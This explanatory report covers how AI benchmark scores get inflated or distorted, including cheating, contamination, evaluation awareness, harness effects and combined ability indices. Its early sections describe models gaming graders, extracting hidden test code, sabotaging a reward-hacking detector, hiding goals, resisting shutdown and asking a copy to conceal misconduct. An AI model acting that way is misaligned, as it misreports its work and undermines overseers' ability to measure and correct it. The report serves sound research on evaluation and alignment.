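Hamin and Edelman distinguish grader gaming, in which a model exploits the automatic scorer, from solution contamination, in which it gains access to the solution. In their examples of solution contamination, models look up answers during a test rather than having seen them in training. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search records of past tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, 4.8% of the records contained a success achieved by gaming the grader. On SWE-bench Verified, which also has faulty tests, the figures were 0.2% for grader gaming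 and 0.1% for solution contamination. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

Even a low rate of cheating can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. If one model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, and another solves 48 honestly and passes four more by cheating, the second scores higher. As NIST notes, this penalises models that follow the intent of their instructions.

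Cheating is easier to count on tasks that nobody can complete honestly. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common coding benchmarks, so that any pass showed the model had cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These rates don't apply to ordinary benchmarks, where a model can also pass by solving the problem.

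### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

If a model cheats often enough, its score can depend mainly on how the evaluator counts the cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when estimating the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

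METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
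| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

To see why the results differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts could therefore place the model's time horizon below, at or above that length.

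Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what Sol could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, this overestimates its ability. Discarding these attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol can pass by any means, which is not the ability the tasks are meant to test.

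METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results, and its lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR said this review did not change its conclusions.

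METR also believes that Sol's rate of cheating depends on the wording of the tasks and on the prompts in the agent software. Another evaluator could therefore find more or less cheating on similar work.

### From exploits to other misconduct

Some researchers have found that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

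In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen3 models on about a thousand examples of exploiting a scoring method in short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models learned to exploit the scoring of new kinds of task, and they preferred graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Not every model showed this wider misbehaviour. Because the training examples demonstrated the exploits, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model discovers them through RL.

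MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first told a model about some exploits, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew had loopholes. The model's misconduct rose on all six tests at about the same time as it learned to exploit the tasks. The tests covered behaviour such as helping malicious users and framing a colleague.

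When the researchers asked this model to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it planned in its written reasoning to hide those goals behind a harmless reply. RLHF made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but did not stop it from misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

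### Changing how the exploit is described

One of Anthropic's most effective remedies was inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model during training that exploiting the scorer is acceptable. They typically explain that exploits help developers find and repair loopholes. With the most effective wordings, the model still exploited the tasks in over 99% of attempts, but it misbehaved 75–90% less elsewhere.

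One explanation is that the prompt changes which tendencies the reward reinforces. If the instructions prohibit exploits, a model has to disobey them to earn the reward, so training strengthens disobedience as well as the exploit. An obedient model can earn the same reward if the instructions permit exploits.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to pass them. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, eight from conversations run by an automated auditor and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation. Runs that learned to exploit the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompts, the model still learned the exploits, but its score stayed close to that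 of models that had never learned them.

Before RL, they also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. But after RL on the exploitable problems, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

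Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an association between reward hacking and misconduct that the model had already learned in pretraining. To test whether documents could create a new association, they trained another copy on texts linking reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After RL, this copy judged actions this way more often. The documents could therefore influence later generalisation, but a model's stated opinion of an exploit poorly predicted what it would learn from using it.

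Inoculation prompts may also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train models on bad behaviour with a prompt that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the training prompt in form, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers generally reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

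Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on data containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 22.3%. Further training on good examples can hide the problem in the same way. These experiments used SFT on artificial datasets, so the rates may not apply to RL in commercial training. But the results show that a model can pass a safety test because the test doesn't resemble its bad training data.

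### Why the results disagree

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families at the UK AI Security Institute. When prompts described the exploits, all four models learned them under most settings, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst of these runs averaged misalignment rates of only about 4–6%, and most of the increase came from the scenarios about disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit, though there was little misconduct for it to reduce.

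Researchers have also trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without first telling the models about the exploits. Both models learned to exploit these tasks and some new ones, but showed almost no wider misconduct. This was true even with prompts describing reward hacking as completely unacceptable, which counts against the idea that disobeying such a prompt is enough to make a model generally disobedient.

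The experiments use different models, tasks and scoring, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Golechha and colleagues corrected some of Anthropic's tests, which had counted confused or meaningless answers as misconduct, so the misconduct rates they report are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. A model may learn separate tricks from varied tasks but something more general from a few repeated exploits. Telling a model about exploits beforehand may also lead it to associate them with stories of misbehaving AI in its pretraining data.

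All of these set-ups are artificial to some degree. The researchers selected or built tasks with loopholes, and several told the model where to look for them. Many of the misconduct tests are invented scenarios that give the model an obvious chance to do harm. The results show that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but they don't show how often it does in released models, whose developers try to remove loopholes and add other safety training.

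### When a model recognises a test

Another weakness of invented scenarios is that a model may recognise them as tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test or evaluation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In the same project, they found evidence that models took fewer hidden, prohibited actions when they were aware of an evaluation than when they were not.

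A model's measured rate of misbehaviour can change because it recognises more tests as tests, even if its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the rate is 8.1%, and if it recognises 90%, the rate is 1.9%. A developer could mistake this fall for an improvement in behaviour. Recognition can also raise the measured rate, if a model is more willing to blackmail someone in a scenario that it identifies as fictional.

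Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme example with six labels attached to otherwise similar questions. After RL on any three of the labels, their model answered questions with those labels and refused the rest. A test using only the training labels would have missed the refusals. They had planted this behaviour, as in their experiment with two labels.

Newer measurements are hard to interpret. *The Score on the Box*, a blog post by LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, reports that Apollo Research found mentions of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol may have become better at concealing its awareness of tests, as LayerLens concludes, but it may also have recognised fewer tests or written less about them. METR's evaluation doesn't show which explanation is right, although METR did observe Sol reasoning about the test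 environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it notices. Golechha and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made one Olmo model more likely to use an exploit without mentioning it. A count of explicit mentions may therefore miss many cases in which a model noticed the test. It may also include some in which the model noticed but behaved no differently.

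### Exploiting a scorer and deceiving a developer

A model can exploit a scorer without recognising that it is being tested, since RL can reinforce an exploit simply because it earns a reward. NIST's definition of cheating does not cover what a model understands. A model can also recognise a test and still solve it honestly. Neither exploiting a scorer nor recognising a test is enough on its own to show that a model is deceiving its developer, which would require it to create a false impression of what it has done or would do.

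Sol's use of hidden source code was an exploit, and its reasoning about the test environment showed some awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. These incidents are much stronger evidence of deception than a high rate of cheating on benchmarks.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour and reported it, since similar monitoring might also catch more dangerous tendencies. That reassurance applies only to tendencies that are as easy to see. METR warned it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said outside evaluators can't rule this out with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

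## How fresh and altered tests reveal the gap

Outsiders can seldom see how a developer trained a model, but they can test it on questions that were probably not in its training data and measure how far its score falls. These may be new questions of the same kind, old questions with different details, familiar tasks with a changed rule, or questions that appeared after the model's training ended. The new test usually differs from the old one in other ways too, so a lower score does not by itself show that the old score was inflated.

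### New questions that match the old ones

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked whether GSM8K scores were inflated. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind, without using language models.

The new problems have to be as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, even a model that has never seen GSM8K will score lower on them, and a researcher could mistake the lower score for an effect of memorisation. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of calculations and wrote a new one of about the same length. Other people solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. The new answers still tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, and models handle larger numbers less well, so the researchers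 removed problems until the answers matched in size.

Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from sets that also held four GSM8K problems, and succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and chance could easily produce the difference. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two older models, trained on text from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both sets. These checks would catch a large mismatch but not one of a point or two.

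Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, so it could do much of the mathematics even though its GSM8K score was too high.

A small fall in score on a fresh test doesn't prove that the original test was absent from the training data. A model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from memorising the answers. Zhang and colleagues favour a similar explanation for Mistral Large, the only model in its family whose score didn't fall, because Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

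### How large a fall has to be

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers each of n independent questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 2 points. A model's scores on two equally hard tests of this size will therefore differ by up to 4 points about 95% of the time through chance alone.

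| Questions in each test | Standard error of a 70% score | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7.0 points | 9.9 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 16,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

With 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and 1,205 in GSM1k, a fall has to exceed about 3.6 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the 8-point falls are well outside the range of chance. However, a researcher who tests 40 models with no inflation should expect about one to show a fall larger than 3.6 points. A consistent pattern across a family of models, like the one for Phi, is therefore better evidence than one model's result.

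### New names and numbers

Writing matched questions by hand is expensive. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that understands a question should be able to solve every version. They also made harder versions with two extra clauses, and versions with a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

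| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically. The drops in the third column come closest to a pure test of this, but they are fairly small. They are also uncertain, because the original score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.4 points at a score of 87%.

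The 5,000 new questions provide less information than 5,000 independent ones, because a model that solves one version of a question will probably solve the others. If each question has m versions, and a model's results on versions of the same question have a correlation of ρ, then N questions in total provide about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If m is 50 and ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 questions are equivalent to about 196 independent ones.

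*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique in ICLR Blogposts, disputes several of the findings. Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought it notable that Gemma 2 9B's score varied by more than 12 points among the 50 sets of 100 questions. But if each answer were independent, the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model that truly understood a question would solve every version of it, so its results shouldn't vary randomly. That describes perfect reasoning reasonably well, but people who understand a question also make arithmetic mistakes.

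The critique also suggested that the new questions were harder. One published template came from a problem about 62 toys, but its program generated totals between 100 and 500. The critique estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with these numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, but this was only one template, and the difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points.

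Mirzadeh and colleagues considered arithmetic a minor factor. They found that 98.9% of Gemma 2 9B's written calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But in a problem with four calculations, that small difference would lower the chance of getting all of them right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain 2.3 points of Gemma's 7.9-point fall.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Their analysis allowed each template to have its own difficulty and compared each original question with its own variants. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The researchers confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers, and when they adjusted for this, half of those changes were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the fall was not significant under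 any of four other prompt formats.

A fall in score that isn't significant may still be real, particularly with only 100 templates. Eight of the 20 models had significant results, and chance alone would produce about one, so the altered questions were probably harder for some of these models. But the results are too weak to support a general claim that language models can't reason.

### Irrelevant details

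Chance can't explain the much larger falls in the last column of the table. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus wrote new irrelevant statements for 945 of the altered problems. Scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added statement a reasonable reader might think relevant, such as an alternative price for the same item. On the 117 questions that remained, no model lost more than about 2 points.

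This suggests that part of the original fall came from ambiguous questions. The answer about the kiwis was still wrong, because small kiwis count towards the total. Asking one language model to choose which statements other language models should be able to ignore is also somewhat circular. When a second model audited the questions, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the falls were still indistinguishable from zero. The stricter set had only 117 questions, so the test could have missed a loss of a few points, but not a collapse as large as the one Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2024.

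### Changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed more than names and numbers, altering an assumption in each of 11 tasks that models could do. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9, predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model with a general method for a task should be able to apply it under the new rule.

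A model could also fail because it misunderstood the rule, so Wu and colleagues asked easier questions that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did much worse under the altered rules, as did the three other models. Most scores stayed above chance, so the models had some general ability as well.

The clearest sign of what the models relied on is that they did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen more examples of them.

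A changed rule can also make a task harder. A musician who is asked for a note from a well-known tune in an unfamiliar key may recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. People may also do worse under unfamiliar rules when they have little time. Wu and colleagues expected them to adapt given enough time, but did not test this. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition reduced the gap but did not close it.

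These models are from 2023, so the gaps are weak evidence about current models. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same ability and has been run on current models.

### Dated and private questions

A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new programming problems, so evaluators can score each model on those that appeared after its training. It also reports signs that some models had overfitted HumanEval.

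A model may do worse on recent problems because they are harder. A second model with later training data can help measure this. Suppose model A scores 60% on problems from before its cut-off date and 45% on later ones, a fall of 15 points. Model B, whose training data extend beyond both sets, scores 62% and 58%. Since B could have seen either set, its 4-point fall is an estimate of the change in difficulty, and the other 11 points of A's fall may be due to contamination. This works only if the change in difficulty affects both models equally and the developers' stated dates are accurate. Tuning can use newer data than pretraining, so a model may have more than one cut-off date.

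Dated questions don't stay new, because later models can train on them. Private questions stay unseen for longer, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues did not expect developers to train on GSM1k, but kept some spare problems in case they did.

Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones or publishing only the best of many results.

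### Signs that a model has seen the test

Researchers can also check for contamination directly by searching the training data, if they have it, for long sequences of words that also appear in the test. This search misses paraphrases, translations and new questions with the same structure.

Another method uses the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. That order is often arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the list should assign it no more probability than any other order. A researcher can calculate the probability that the model assigns to the whole list in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model had no exposure to the published order, that order would rank first only 1% of the time. But many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this test needs. The test also misses questions that appeared in the training data individually or in a different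 order, and it may miss a list that appeared only a few times.

For multiple-choice tests, a researcher can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. Many wrong answers are possible, so a model that reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the question. However, a model might guess some options without having seen the test, such as 30 when the others are 10, 20 and 40. A model may also remember a question and its correct answer but not the wrong options.

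Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more points on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest falls but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability but their scores fell little, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. A model can therefore be trained on some of a test without gaining much from it, as Schaeffer and colleagues also found when they added as many as ten copies of MATH to the training data.

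### The same model in different software

A model's score also depends on the harness or scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to the test. This software supplies instructions and tools, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

The effect can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with two harnesses for OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for its models.

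| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum reasoning effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 36 points. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

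Both results are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models under the same conditions, and believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed in it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. It may also allow a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

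However, two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described how the same kinds of memory feature let Sol finish a game that no leading model could get far in with the official harness.

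Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. That is as large as many of the gains developers announce between models. The effect is usually smaller on tests where the model only answers questions. One OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, depending on the prompt and sampling temperature. The test has only 198 questions, so even a 6-point difference could be chance.

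Less visible choices also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can change coding agents' scores by several points. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned errors or cut answers short, which lowers a model's score if the evaluator counts those answers as wrong.

Evaluators may also leave out tasks that don't run on their computers. OpenAI once used 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for this reason. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%, but only 66.8% if it also failed the other 23.

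A drop in score from an old test to a new one is informative only if the evaluator runs both in the same way. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold sufficient for comparing models, but recommends using the leading commercial products to find the limit of what current systems can do.

### How quickly models solved hard private tests

Developers' best models have improved quickly on two tests designed to be difficult. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for the Anthropic model of that name. Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness.

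FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025 and that Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

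The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the version Astra took had 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports that the revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in easier tiers. Some of these errors may have lowered earlier scores. But even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, and early models had lost credit for a correct answer on every one of them, this would explain less than half of the rise.

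If the problems stayed private, models can't have reached these scores by remembering the answers, and must have learned methods that work on new problems of the same kind. This is strong evidence against the view that current models succeed only on questions nearly identical to ones they have seen, which some results from 2023 and 2024 had made plausible.

The way Astra played ARC-AGI-3 supports this. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. A model that tried actions at random would have needed far more. The human players came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had recruited without selecting for skill at puzzles. Astra also wrote notes that reduced each game to objects, positions and rules, and used them to plan its moves.

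These results are weaker evidence of how well models handle other kinds of problems. Developers knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 for months before Astra's test, and some of the games are public. Developers seldom disclose whether they have trained a model on similar games. Such training could teach a model a real skill at discovering the rules of small games without making it equally good at discovering how a company or a laboratory works. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

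FrontierMath is also limited to problems with answers that an evaluator can check, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or recognise that a line of research is failing. Once models solve nearly every problem, evaluators need harder or different ones to distinguish between the models and find the limits of their abilities.

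## How general ability is estimated from many scores

Researchers estimate a model's general ability by combining scores from many benchmarks and looking for what the scores have in common. Individual scores, such as GPT-6 Astra's high scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, don't show general ability because each depends on the difficulty of one set of problems and on skills specific to those problems. Combining scores reduces the effect of a fault in one test, but a fault that many tests share can still distort the estimate.

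### Separating ability from difficulty

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams and questionnaires. In its common two-parameter form, it gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. If a is 2, it succeeds 88% of the time. The same formula can describe a whole benchmark's score if its questions are about equally hard. For multiple-choice tests, a version with an extra term keeps the prediction from falling below the score expected from guessing.

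A single score can't separate a model's ability from the benchmark's difficulty. If a is 1, a score of 73% shows only that ability θ is one unit above difficulty b. A strong model on a hard benchmark could get that score, and so could a weak model on an easy one. Testing many models on the same benchmark ranks them, but doesn't show whether the ranking reflects general ability or something narrower, such as practice with the benchmark's format.

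Overlapping tests solve the first problem. Suppose an old model scores 12% on a medium benchmark, a newer one scores 50% on the medium benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and the newest scores 50% on the hard one. If a equals 1, each model is two units ahead of the previous one, so the newest is four units ahead of the oldest even though they have no benchmark in common.

These units have no natural zero or size. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every a. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale, for instance by assigning ability values to two models.

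A benchmark is also informative only about models within a certain range of ability. If all its questions are about equally hard, it separates models near that level well but gives little information about others. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that spreading the same number of questions over many levels of difficulty covers more models but measures each one less precisely.

### One score that doesn't fit

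Suppose researchers have estimated the difficulty of four benchmarks from other models' results, with *a* equal to 1 for all of them. A new model's scores on the first three fit an ability of 1 exactly, but its score on the fourth does not.

| Benchmark | Difficulty b | Expected score if θ = 1 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 88% | 88% |
| B | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| C | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 2 | 27% | 62% |

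The score on D is 35 points higher than the others predict, and on its own it would imply an ability of 2.5. With 100 questions, the standard error of a 27% score is about 4.4 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The model may have seen D's questions in training, or its developer may have trained it on similar ones. It may also be unusually good at D's subject, or have been run with a better harness than the models used to estimate D's difficulty. The formula can show that the score is higher than expected, but not why. Testing the model on a different benchmark on the same subject would show whether it is good at the subject in general.

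Including D in the estimate partly hides the problem. The ability that best fits all four scores is about 1.5, which predicts 92%, 82%, 62% and 38%. The excess on D shrinks to about 25 points, and the model now seems to underperform on the other three. It is therefore better to leave a suspect benchmark out of the ability estimate used to check it.

### What a dominant first factor means

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between benchmarks across many models. In the simplest case, it treats each score, after putting all the benchmarks on a common scale, as

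score on benchmark i = λᵢ · f + eᵢ

where f is a hidden factor that affects every benchmark, λᵢ is the benchmark's loading on it, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.72, and the factor accounts for 81% of the variation in the first benchmark and 64% in the second. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, researchers add more.

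*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies of this kind. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found that one factor, which they called artificial general ability, accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

A dominant first factor means that a model with a high score on one benchmark usually has high scores on the others. It does not identify the cause, which could be general reasoning, model size, the quality of the training data or practice with common test formats. The first factor also tends to be strong when the models compared range from very small to very large, because the largest do better at nearly everything.

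If mathematics benchmarks measure a specific mathematical ability as well as general ability, their scores should correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on other subjects, such as history (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally, the data give no reason to treat mathematics as a separate ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

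The best-known combined score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Its statistical model is close to the item response formula. Each AI model has a single ability value, and its expected score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on several of them, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

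Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch AI's scale, and GPT-5 scores 150 at medium reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best available model's score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), and that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on Epoch AI's September 2026 page about the model, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. On this measure, progress since 2024 has therefore been fast and fairly steady, with no clear sign of a second acceleration.

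A difference of a few index points can correspond to a large difference in scores on a hard benchmark. For example, GPT-5 nano, with an index of 139, scored 8% on an early set of FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini, with an index of 142, scored 19%. The same 3 points would make almost no difference on a benchmark where both models scored close to the maximum.

The index's ranking of models is more convincing than its measurement of the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that there is no known scale on which every unit represents the same amount of ability. In the ECI, equal steps are equal changes in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark, which is a reasonable convention. Another scale could rank the models identically but show a larger or smaller acceleration in 2024.

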